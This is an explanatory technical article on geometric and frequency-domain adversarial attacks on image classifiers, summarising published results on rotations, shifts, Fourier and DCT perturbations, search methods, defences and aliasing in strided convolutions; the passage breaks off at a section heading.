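# Geometric and frequency-domain attacks on image classifiers

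## What are geometric and frequency-domain attacks?

Geometric and frequency-domain attacks alter a picture so that an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. In a geometric attack, the attacker moves the picture's content by rotating it, shifting it a few pixels, rescaling it or bending it locally. In a frequency-domain attack, the attacker treats the picture as a sum of slow and fast waves of brightness and changes selected waves. An altered picture that fools the classifier in this way is called an adversarial example, whatever method produced it. Most research on adversarial examples has dealt with pixel-norm attacks, in which the attacker adds a small amount to the pixel values and keeps the overall change below a fixed size. Work on geometric and frequency-domain attacks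 borrows most of its vocabulary from that research.

### From pixels to a label

A picture reaches the classifier as a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale each brightness value to lie between 0 and 1, so that a grey picture of h by w pixels is a vector x of hw numbers, and a colour picture, with its red, green and blue channels, a vector of 3hw. A neural network passes this vector through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. The last one yields a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into positive numbers that sum to 1:

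$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The label is the class with the largest p. For example, if the logits for cat, dog and ship are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax values are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is cat.

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong that answer is. Developers commonly use the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class y. If the picture shows a cat, the loss is about 0.41; if it shows a dog, about 1.41. In training, the developer holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, using the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the picture and raise the loss.

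A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its two highest scores tie, and the label changes when an input crosses it. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) defines a classifier's robustness at a given picture as the size of the smallest permitted change that alters the label. For CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, two networks trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, the average change needed was about 100 times smaller than a typical natural image, measured by straight-line length. A change in a random direction has to be larger by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of input values, which is why a network can classify noisy images correctly and still be fooled by a deliberately chosen change.

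A toy example from the same article shows that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and still fragile. One class contains vertical stripes and the other horizontal stripes, but the images in the first class are also all very slightly brighter than those in the second. A linear classifier that relies only on this brightness difference makes no mistakes, but an imperceptible change in overall brightness is enough to reverse its answer.

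In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) call an altered image adversarial if it changes the classifier's label and is visually similar to the original. The second condition is needed because an attacker who repaints a cat as a dog also changes the label, but has simply produced a picture of a dog. They admit that visual similarity is extraordinarily difficult to define rigorously, because the definition would have to capture human perception in a formula. Researchers usually use pixel norms as a substitute.

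### Budgets and the standard attacks

Write δ for the change added to a picture. Its L2 norm is the Euclidean length and its L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

Turning one grey-scale pixel from black to white has size 1 in both the L2 and L-infinity norms. The budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. CIFAR-10 is a set of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. A usual L-infinity budget for it is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018) quotes 44.71% accuracy under this budget for what was then the most successful defence. An L-infinity budget does not limit how many values change. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 change of about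 1.74.

Why so small a change can matter is clearest for a linear score, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, consider an attacker who adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. The score then rises by εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m the average absolute weight. With n = 3,072, m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255 the rise is 0.96, although no value has moved by more than about 3% of its range. Networks are not linear overall, but over a short distance they are often close to it, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) exploits this in a single step:

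$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here θ are the weights and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the step on a logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. For logistic regression, the step is exactly the worst possible perturbation. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

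In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step length, S the set of permitted changes and Π the projection, which returns the picture to the nearest point within the budget. For L-infinity this means capping each value's total change at ε and keeping the result between 0 and 1. For L2 the attacker steps along the gradient itself and shortens the total change to length ε whenever it has grown longer. PGD often begins at a random point inside the budget, and a careful attacker repeats it from several. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points for each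 of a handful of pictures and found the final losses tightly clustered, which is their reason for thinking that other attacks using only gradients will seldom do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as arguably the most widely used attack of this type.

The Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack also recur in the literature. The Carlini-Wagner attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the change to the image. It minimises that size plus a weighted penalty that falls to zero once the network gives the label the attacker wants. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that set their step length automatically with two attacks of other designs.

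### Moving the picture

Pixel norms are a poor measure of visual similarity when the content of an image moves. Suppose a row of black and white stripes has pixel values 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting it by one place, with the last pixel wrapping around to the start, gives 1, 0, 1, 0. Every pixel has changed by 1, almost 32 times the budget of 8/255, yet a person sees the same stripes. A blank grey row of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 differs from the original by only 0.5 per pixel, so it is closer to the original in both norms than the shifted stripes are. The size of the mismatch depends on the picture. In a row that brightens by 2/255 from each pixel to the next, the same shift changes every value except the one at the end by just 2/255. A large distance in a pixel norm is therefore very weak evidence that two pictures look different, although a small distance is decent evidence that they look alike.

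A geometric attack therefore needs a budget in other units. Engstrom and colleagues describe a rotation by θ degrees about the centre followed by a shift of (δu, δv) pixels, which takes the pixel at position (u, v) to

$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \delta u \\ \delta v \end{pmatrix}$$

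Rotating images by up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to about a tenth of their size in each direction, or 3 pixels on CIFAR-10, cut a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93% to 3%. For each image, the attacker chooses only an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. For local warps, the attacker instead chooses a flow field, which gives every pixel its own displacement.

Most such movements end between pixels. A point 10 pixels to the right of the centre, rotated by 30 degrees, lands at (8.66, 5), and no pixel sits there. Software deals with this by working backwards: for each pixel of the new picture it computes the point (x, y) in the old picture from which the content comes, then estimates the brightness at that point from the pixels around it. Bilinear interpolation is the common estimate. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*,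 write it as

$$V = \sum_{n}\sum_{m} U_{nm}\,\max(0, 1-|x-m|)\,\max(0, 1-|y-n|)$$

where U holds the old pixel values, with n numbering the rows and m the columns. Only the four surrounding pixels get a weight above zero, and nearer ones get more. Suppose the upper two have values 0.2 and 0.6, the lower two 0.4 and 0.8, and the point lies a quarter of the way across and halfway down. The weights are 0.375 and 0.125 in the upper row and the same in the lower, and the estimate is 0.4.

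Jaderberg and colleagues wanted a component that lets a network crop or straighten its own input, and training it required a gradient with respect to position. The formula provides this gradient. In the example, moving the point to the right raises the estimate by 0.4 per pixel, which is the difference between the neighbouring pixel values. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and the shift, so an attacker can run gradient ascent over three numbers instead of the thousands that PGD works on.

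Interpolation blurs fine detail when an image moves by a fraction of a pixel. For example, shifting stripes with pixel values 0, 1, 0, 1 by half a pixel makes every interpolated value 0.5, which erases the stripes. A network that fails after a small rotation may therefore have failed partly because of the blur.

The word "geometric" has two meanings in this literature, and Fawzi and colleagues use both in their article subtitled "A geometrical perspective". It can refer to moving image content, as above, or to the shape of the decision boundary in the space of all possible pixel vectors. DeepFool, which exploits that shape, treats the boundary near an image as flat, computes the shortest step across it, takes that step and repeats until the label changes. It changes pixel values rather than rotating the image, so it is a pixel-norm attack, as are most boundary-geometry methods. The word "rotation"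 can also mislead. Goodfellow and colleagues mention that rotating x by a small angle towards the gradient reliably yields adversarial examples, but x is the vector of pixel values, and the objects in the picture stay upright.

### Pictures as sums of waves

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness rises and falls across a picture. For example, the row of pixels (5, 3, 5, 3) equals 4 times the flat pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) plus 1 times the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). The flat pattern has the lowest possible frequency, zero, and the alternating pattern has the highest frequency a row of pixels can have. The energy of the row, meaning the sum of its squared values, is 25 + 9 + 25 + 9 = 68, of which 64 comes from the flat part and 4 from the alternating part. The two energies add up to the total because the two patterns multiplied together entry by entry sum to zero. Parseval's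 theorem extends this to signals of any length, so the L2 size of a change is the same whether it is computed from pixels or from frequencies, given suitable scaling.

An attacker who changes each sample by 1 can add the flat pattern, which gives a brighter row, (6, 4, 6, 4), or the alternating pattern, which gives a row with more contrast, (6, 2, 6, 2). The two changes are the same size in every pixel norm, including L-infinity, where both measure 1, and L2, where both measure 2. A classifier may still respond to them very differently. For example, a linear score with the weights (1, −1, 1, −1) doesn't change when the row brightens but rises by 4 when the contrast increases. Frequency-domain attacks exploit such differences, and unlike a shift of the stripes, they can often be kept within an ordinary pixel budget.

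For a whole picture the waves run in two directions. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), familiar from JPEG compression, writes an N by N picture as a weighted sum of cosine patterns, with the weights

$$X_{k,l} = c_k c_l \sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_{m,n}\cos\frac{\pi(2m+1)k}{2N}\cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)l}{2N}$$

where c₀ = √(1/N) and every other c is √(2/N). The indices k and l give the frequency down and across the picture. Small values of both belong to slow changes such as a sky that darkens towards the top, large values to pixel-by-pixel texture, and a range of them makes up a frequency band. To confine a change to one band, an attacker transforms it, sets the weights outside the band to zero and transforms back. Exactly what counts as one frequency depends on the transform, though. The alternating pattern above is not itself a DCT pattern, and the DCT spreads its energy of 4 over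 two of them, about 3.41 in the fastest and 0.59 in a slower one.

The alternating pattern belongs to the discrete Fourier transform, which uses full waves that can start at any point in their cycle:

$$F(k,l) = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_{m,n}\, e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{km}{M}+\frac{ln}{N}\right)}$$

for a picture of M rows and N columns. Each F(k, l) is a complex number. Its absolute value is the amplitude, or how strong that wave is, and its angle is the phase, which fixes where the crests lie. If the whole picture shifts by a rows and b columns, and whatever leaves one edge re-enters at the opposite one, then substituting m − a for m and n − b for n in the sum gives

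$$F'(k,l) = F(k,l)\, e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{ka}{M}+\frac{lb}{N}\right)}$$

The added factor always has absolute value 1, so a circular shift changes only the phases, not the amplitudes. For example, the striped row 0, 1, 0, 1 is 0.5 times the flat pattern minus 0.5 times the alternating one. A one-pixel circular shift turns the minus into a plus, which changes the alternating part's phase by 180 degrees and keeps its amplitude at 0.5. Amplitudes do change in a half-pixel shift by interpolation, which removes the alternating part, and in a shift that leaves a black strip at the edge, which adds new content to the picture. The DCT has no separate phase, and a shift generally redistributes its weights.

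### Measuring an attack

Researchers mainly report robust accuracy and attack success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images whose label the attack changes as intended, but papers differ on which images they count. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 test images correctly and an attack then makes it mislabel 45 of those 90. Robust accuracy is 45%. The success rate is 50% if the researchers attack only the images that the network first labeled correctly, and 55% if they count every image with a wrong label at the end. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a label chosen beforehand.

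Both figures depend on how strong the attack is. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 defence whose logits were so large that the computed gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, which left PGD without a usable gradient. Dividing all the logits by a constant restored the gradient without changing any predicted label, and gave a much more accurate measurement. High robust accuracy under a single attack may therefore reflect a weak attack, whether the attack changes angles, frequencies or pixels.

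Attackers also differ in what they know. In the white-box setting, they have the network and its weights, so they can compute gradients. Black-box attackers don't have this access. Some send images to the model and use its answers, as in Square Attack, the query-based part of AutoAttack, where it is allowed 5,000 queries. Querying suits rotations because an attacker can try many angles and keep one that fools the model. Others build adversarial examples on their own model and rely on transfer, the tendency of one network's adversarial examples to fool another. The setting can greatly affect measured accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist PGD kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks.

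## How much accuracy do small rotations and shifts remove?

Engstrom and colleagues used rotations and shifts to reduce a standard CIFAR-10 network to 3% accuracy. Under the same budget, these attacks removed 73 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST, 90 on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The loss depended heavily on how the attacker searched for the rotation and shift. Gradient search, the usual choice for pixel-norm attacks, did badly.

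### Manitest and the smallest movement that changes a label

Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, had already shown that small movements can fool networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They set no budget and asked instead how far a picture has to move before its label changes. For a picture I and a classifier f, their score is

$$\Delta(I; f) = \min_{\tau} \frac{d(e,\tau)}{\|I\|} \quad \text{subject to } f(I_\tau) \neq f(I)$$

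where τ is a movement, I_τ the moved picture, e the movement that leaves everything in place and d a distance between movements. The L2 distance between the two pictures would be a poor choice for d, because it stops growing once an object no longer overlaps its old position. A single white pixel on a black row is √2 away from its original in L2 after moving one place, and still √2 away after moving five. Fawzi and Frossard therefore add up the small L2 changes along the shortest path of intermediate pictures, which gives 5√2 for the five places. Their search visits movements in order of increasing distance and stops at the first one that changes the label.

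On MNIST, for combinations of shift, rotation and scaling, the average score ranged from 0.6 for a linear classifier to 1.5 for a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the picture. On CIFAR-10, the score rose as the network gained layers. Even so, for pictures with an average score or lower, the movement that fooled the three-layer network was hardly perceptible. That network was weak by later standards, with an error of 22.7% on unmoved pictures. Engstrom and colleagues set out to count how many pictures fail within a given budget, which an average smallest movement does not measure.

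### Three ways to search

Engstrom and colleagues look for the rotation angle θ and the shift (δu, δv) that raise the loss most:

$$\max_{\delta u,\,\delta v,\,\theta} L\big(T(x;\delta u,\delta v,\theta),\,y\big)$$

Here T is the rotation and shift defined earlier, and y is the correct label. Rotation is again limited to 30 degrees either way, and the shift to 3 pixels in each direction on MNIST and CIFAR-10, or 24 pixels on 299-by-299 ImageNet images. Black fills any space left empty. Rotation can move the outer parts of an image farther than the shift can. Rotating by an angle θ moves a point r pixels from the centre by 2r sin(θ/2), so a 30-degree rotation moves the midpoint of a CIFAR-10 image's edge about 8 pixels.

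They compared three searches:

- The gradient search starts from a random setting and takes 200 steps of projected gradient ascent on the angle and the two shifts, with a step size of 0.01 times the permitted range.
- The grid search tries every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, which makes 775 settings. On CIFAR-10 the angles are 2 degrees apart and the shifts 1.5 pixels apart.
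- Worst-of-k draws k settings at random and keeps the one on which the network does worst. Engstrom and colleagues mostly use k = 10.

Only the gradient search needs the network's weights. A black-box attacker can run the other two searches, and even the full grid search takes far fewer queries than the 5,000-query limit for Square Attack in AutoAttack.

Accuracy of the standard networks in Engstrom and colleagues' tests:

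| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random setting | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid of 775 settings | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

A single random rotation and shift, not chosen to fool the network, lowers accuracy by 32 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the weakness matters outside security too, since objects in real photographs are not always upright and centred. Gradient search lowered accuracy more than a single random try only on MNIST, and even there ten random tries lowered it further.

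The results for ten random draws also indicate that some CIFAR-10 pictures are much more vulnerable than others. If every picture were equally likely to survive a random movement, 0.6093 to the tenth power, or about 0.7%, would survive ten independent draws, but 20% did. Engstrom and colleagues counted the grid settings at which each picture fails and found that most pictures fail at only a small number, while a sizeable minority fail at a fifth or more. The grid search finds both kinds, whereas ten random draws catch a picture that fails at 20% of settings about 89% of the time and one that fails at 2% only about 18% of the time.

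Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts did. On CIFAR-10, a grid search over shifts alone reduced accuracy to 66.17%, and one over angles alone reduced it to 24.71%. On ImageNet, the figures were 60.42% and 44.98%. On MNIST, combining the two lowered accuracy by 73 points, compared with about 10 for shifts alone and 28 for rotations alone.

### How far the figures vary

Standard networks also lose most of their accuracy in other measurements with the same budget, but the amount left varies. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested 1,000 pictures from each dataset and found 0.0% accuracy left on MNIST and 5.9% on CIFAR-10. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, used a coarser grid of 300 settings (12 angles and 5 shifts along each axis) and found 0.19% left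 on MNIST and 25.94% on CIFAR-10. The coarser grid is probably not the main reason for the higher CIFAR-10 figure, since ten random settings were enough to bring Engstrom and colleagues' network down to 20%. Rowe and colleagues also used a much wider network. Figures differ even within Engstrom and colleagues' paper, where the main table gives 2.80% for the standard CIFAR-10 network under grid search and a second table gives 8.08%, without explanation.

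Engstrom and colleagues' figure of 26% accuracy on MNIST looks high. *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, an earlier workshop version of the study by Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues, searched a finer grid of 4,900 settings, with 1-pixel steps and 100 angles, and reduced a standard MNIST network's accuracy to 0.01%. The gap may come partly from the finer grid and partly from the network. The later study's MNIST network averages its last layer over all positions in the image, which should make it less sensitive to where the digit is, and it kept almost 90% accuracy under shifts alone. An ordinary MNIST network probably keeps less than 26%.

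A grid search can also miss failures between its points, so each of these figures is an upper limit on accuracy under a perfect search.

It is debatable how small these movements are. The workshop paper counts the settings that a grid search chose when combined with small pixel changes to attack an MNIST network trained on moved digits. Most were at the extremes of the permitted range. A person still gives a picture tilted by 30 degrees the same label, but the tilt is plainly visible, unlike a pixel change of 8/255.

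### Why gradients fail here

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few random images from each dataset against the angle and the horizontal shift. The surfaces have many separate peaks, most too low to change the label. Gradient ascent climbs the peak nearest its starting point and stays there.

A gradient search over rotation angles can miss an angle that fools the classifier, even when a grid search finds it. Suppose that, in a problem with two classes, the loss for one picture is 0.2 at 0 degrees, rises to 0.5 at 8 degrees, falls to 0.3 at 14 and rises again to 2.5 at 22. The classifier mislabels the picture when the loss exceeds log 2, about 0.69. A gradient search that starts at 4 degrees climbs to 8 degrees and stops with the label still correct. A grid with 2-degree steps tries 22 degrees and succeeds. Real networks also may fail at one angle, give the right answer at a larger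 one and fail again further on. On MNIST the loss surfaces have fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the near-zero gradient gives the search almost no direction.

Pixel-norm attacks don't seem to have this problem, although their loss also has more than one peak. Mądry and colleagues ran such attacks from many random starts, and all of them ended at similar losses, so it hardly mattered which peak an attack reached. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the number of dimensions explains the difference. An attacker using rotations and shifts can vary only three numbers, and at a low peak no small change to them raises the loss. A pixel-norm attack on a CIFAR-10 picture can vary 3,072 numbers, so it is much less likely to reach a point where every small change lowers the loss. Engstrom and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the plots.

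The small number of dimensions also makes exhaustive search practical. Testing five settings for each of three numbers means trying 125 combinations, while testing five for each of 3,072 pixel values means trying more than 10^2000.

A gradient search that does no better than a single random guess might be badly tuned. More random starts would help it, since each start is itself a random guess. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) repeated the comparison with a grid of the same 775 settings, and the grid again found the most adversarial examples. This result supports using a grid to measure robustness to rotation and shift, although a better gradient method may exist.

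### Does the damage come from cropping?

Rotating or shifting a picture inside a fixed frame pushes part of it out of view and leaves black areas at the edges. The network might fail because part of the object is missing, which would make the attack less interesting. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues placed each picture on a larger black canvas, so that no rotation or shift could push any of it out of the frame, and trained new networks on these padded pictures.

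The grid search still reduced the padded network's accuracy from 73.60% to 15.38% on ImageNet, below the 31.42% left in the ordinary setting, and from 91.81% to 6.55% on CIFAR-10. Lost content therefore can't be the main cause. On CIFAR-10, the padded network was more accurate than the ordinary one under shifts alone (83.38% against 66.17%) but less accurate under rotations alone (12.44% against 24.71%).

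Filling the empty space with a mirror image of the picture, which removes the black wedges, didn't protect the CIFAR-10 network either. Its accuracy under attack was 5.37%, compared with 8.08% with black filling. The filling matters more for networks trained on randomly rotated and shifted pictures. One trained with black filling had 59.87% accuracy when the attack also used black, but 40.55% when the attack used mirror filling, so part of what it learned was specific to black borders. Tramèr and Boneh point out that the black pixels also make these attacks easy to detect on CIFAR-10, so an attacker trying to avoid detection would need a different filling.

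Standard training already gave the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks some protection because it used randomly cropped versions of each picture. Without the random crops, accuracy under the grid search fell from 31.42% to 16.52% on ImageNet and from 2.80% to 1.86% on CIFAR-10.

### Networks trained to resist pixel changes

Adversarial training against L-infinity attacks gives almost no protection against rotation and shift. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, the grid search reduced the accuracy of L-infinity-trained networks to 1.20% on MNIST and 6.02% on CIFAR-10, while the standard MNIST network kept 26.02%. The L-infinity-trained MNIST network's extra weakness comes from shifts. Under shifts alone it kept 34.13% accuracy, compared with 89.80% for the standard network, but under rotations alone the two were about equal, at 72.03% and 70.98%. In the workshop paper, the L-infinity-trained MNIST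 network kept about 89% accuracy against a wide range of pixel-norm attacks and 0.00% against the fine grid of rotations and shifts.

On CIFAR-10, studies disagree about whether L-infinity training slightly raises or slightly lowers accuracy on rotated and shifted pictures. Engstrom and colleagues measured a rise from 2.80% to 6.02%, and the averages Tramèr and Boneh report imply a rise from 5.9% to about 9%. Rowe and colleagues measured a fall, from 25.94% to between 15.50% and 18.51% for two L-infinity-trained networks. In all three studies, the L-infinity-trained networks still mislabel more than four-fifths of the pictures.

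Tramèr and Boneh give a possible reason in a toy problem, in which each input has one strong feature at a known position and many weak ones. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, the strong feature has mean y and standard deviation 0.5, and each of 10,000 weak features has mean 0.02y and standard deviation 1. The sign of the strong feature then gives the right label 97.7% of the time, as does the sign of the sum of the weak features.

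Pixel changes and shifts damage different features. An L-infinity change of 0.04 reverses the mean of every weak feature, so their sum is right only 2.3% of the time, while the strong feature hardly changes. A classifier that has to resist pixel changes should therefore rely on the strong feature. But a shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction can move that feature to any of 49 positions. A classifier that still uses the original position then gets a weak feature and is right about 51% of the time. Ignoring all 49 positions avoids this problem but leaves only weak features, whose means the pixel attack can reverse.

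Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can avoid this choice in the toy problem. If the strong feature can move to N positions, the average error under the two attacks is at least one half minus a term proportional to 1/√N, so for large N the classifier does little better than guessing. *Can we have it all?* also proves a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness in a simple statistical setting. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real images are much more complex. A real object covers many pixels and has many features that move together, so their proof helps explain the MNIST result but does not show that a network for photographs must fail in the same way.

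### Rotation, shift and pixel changes together

An attacker can also move a picture and then add a small pixel change. Engstrom and colleagues used PGD to add pixel changes after moving images at random or by grid search. They found that the combined attack reduced accuracy in an "(approximately) additive manner", meaning that the total loss was roughly the sum of the two separate losses. The workshop version had described the effect as disproportionate. On that version's L-infinity-trained MNIST network, pixel changes alone reduced accuracy by 2.1% and random movements alone by 20%, but the two together reduced it by 40%.

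Later tests suggest that combining pixel changes with rotations and shifts lowers accuracy more than using either kind of attack alone. Tramèr and Boneh made the two attacks share one budget, so an attacker who uses a fraction β of the permitted rotation and shift may use only 1 − β of the permitted pixel change. On networks trained against both attacks, choosing one kind of attack for each picture reduced accuracy to 83.8% on MNIST and 65.7% on CIFAR-10, while mixing them reduced it to 62.6% and 56.0%. They also prove that, for linear classifiers in a version of their toy problem, mixing pixel changes with movement is stronger than choosing the better of the two, but mixing pixel changes measured by two different norms is not.

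Rowe and colleagues combined both attacks at full budget, changing pixels by about 8/255 after the worst rotation and shift. Their two L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks kept between 3.00% and 4.49% accuracy. The separate losses add up to more than the networks' starting accuracy, so we can't tell from these figures whether the effect is additive. But more than half of the pictures that survived both attacks when applied separately failed when the attacks were combined. Those survivors made up 9.85% of the test set for one network and 11.19% for the other. Testing a network against each attack in turn therefore overstates how well it will do against an attacker who uses both.

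### What the study's own remedies recover

The obvious defense is to train the network on randomly rotated and shifted images. Engstrom and colleagues did this with rotations and shifts drawn from the same range as the attack, and raised accuracy under the grid search to 95.79% on MNIST and 58.90% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, accuracy under the grid search rose only from 31.42% to 32.90%, and accuracy on the original images fell by ten points to 65.96%.

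Random movements are seldom the harmful ones, so the next step was to train on worse cases. Running the full grid on every training picture would make training take hundreds of times as long. Worst-of-10 training instead draws ten random movements for each picture, runs the network on all of them and trains on the one with the highest loss. Each update needs ten forward passes and one backward pass, instead of one of each, and training takes about six times as long. Accuracy under the grid search rose to 69.17% on CIFAR-10 and 52.76% on ImageNet, and the ImageNet network's accuracy on unmoved pictures did not fall (76.14%).

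The second remedy leaves the network unchanged. The classifier makes several copies of the input image, each randomly shifted by up to 5% of the image size and rotated by up to 15 degrees, and returns the most common label across the copies. Random movements cause fewer errors than worst-case ones, so if most settings give the right label, the majority vote should override an attacker's single bad setting.

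Accuracy under the grid search, with and without voting:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |
| Standard, with voting | 18.80% | 7.85% | 40.21% |
| Random movements, up to 30 degrees | 95.79% | 58.90% | 32.90% |
| Worst-of-10, up to 30 degrees | 97.32% | 69.17% | 52.76% |
| Worst-of-10, up to 30 degrees, with voting | 96.95% | 77.33% | 56.45% |
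| Worst-of-10, up to 40 degrees, with voting | 98.47% | 81.52% | 56.23% |

Voting on its own is unreliable. It lowered the standard MNIST network's accuracy from 26.02% to 18.80%. It also lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 12 points on unmoved pictures, while raising it by only 5 under attack. One likely reason is that some copies are turned even further than the attacked picture. If the attacker has turned a digit by 30 degrees, a copy turned another 15 degrees the same way is at 45, well outside what the network has learned. The other MNIST results fit this explanation. Voting slightly lowered the accuracy of both networks trained on movements of up to 30 degrees, and slightly raised that of both networks trained on up to 40.

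Even the best ImageNet result, 56.45%, is about 20 points below a standard network's accuracy without an attack. Engstrom and colleagues expect that a more reliable search for the worst rotation and shift would improve training further. However, more random draws per image soon take a lot of computation, and gradient search is too weak to replace them.

A finer search may also reduce the recovered accuracy. In the workshop paper, an MNIST network trained on random movements of up to 30 degrees had 86.21% accuracy against the grid of 4,900 settings. In the later study, a similarly trained network had 95.79% accuracy against a grid of 775 settings. The two networks have different designs, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the grid.

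## Why does moving an image change the answer?

The best-tested explanation for why shifting an image changes a convolutional network's answer is that most of these networks shrink their internal images by dropping rows and columns. A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so its output moves along with its input. Dropping rows and columns breaks this property, because whether a feature survives then depends on whether it falls on a row or column that the network keeps. Image borders and the choice of training photographs also affect sensitivity to shifts, and sensitivity to rotation has further causes.

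### What a strided layer discards

For a row of pixels x and a filter with weights w, the output of a convolution at position n is

$$y[n] = \sum_k w_k\, x[n-k]$$

Shifting the row one place to the right replaces x[n − k] with x[n − 1 − k], so the sum becomes y[n − 1]. The output also moves one place to the right and is otherwise the same.

If a row of pixels is treated as a loop, a filter that subtracts from each pixel the one to its left turns 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. The usual next step, a function called ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. This leaves 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, which marks each place where dark turns to bright. Shifting the row moves the marks and changes nothing else. Many networks, including ResNet50, average their last layer over all positions, and here that average is 0.25 before and after the shift.

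A layer with a stride of 2 keeps only every second value, which saves memory and computation. It keeps 0, 1, 0, 1 from the original row but 0, 0, 0, 0 from the shifted row, so both edges disappear and the average drops from 0.5 to 0.

This effect is aliasing, in which waves too fast for the coarser grid reappear on it as slower ones. In the example, the filtered row contains the fast wave 1, −1, 1, −1 with a strength of 0.25. Every second value of this wave is the same, so sampling turns it into a constant, which adds 0.25 to the average for the original row and subtracts 0.25 for the shifted row.

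A shift of two places does no harm in a single layer with a stride of two, but strides multiply from layer to layer. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) put the combined stride of the ImageNet network InceptionResNetV2 at 60, so only one in 3,600 (60²) shifts is guaranteed to leave its output unchanged.

### How often one pixel matters

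Azulay and Weiss tested six trained networks on 1,000 random ImageNet pictures, moving or enlarging each picture by one pixel in four ways. In the first test, they moved a crop of the picture diagonally by one pixel. In the second, they shrank the picture until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. In the third, they filled the black background with colours from the picture, and in the fourth, they enlarged the small picture by one pixel instead of moving it.

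Moving the crop changed the label of 5% to 14% of pictures in the five networks with reported figures, and moving the small photograph changed 11% to 29%. The tests used a fixed change for every picture and did not search for a harmful one, so an attacker who could choose the shift would change more labels. However, a changed label is not always a new error, since the network may go from one wrong label to another.

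Next, they trained simple classifiers on the output of layers at different depths in three of the networks and repeated the one-pixel shift. The label changed less than 5% of the time for classifiers trained on early layers, and the rate grew with depth, as expected if each strided layer adds to the problem.

### Blurring before sampling

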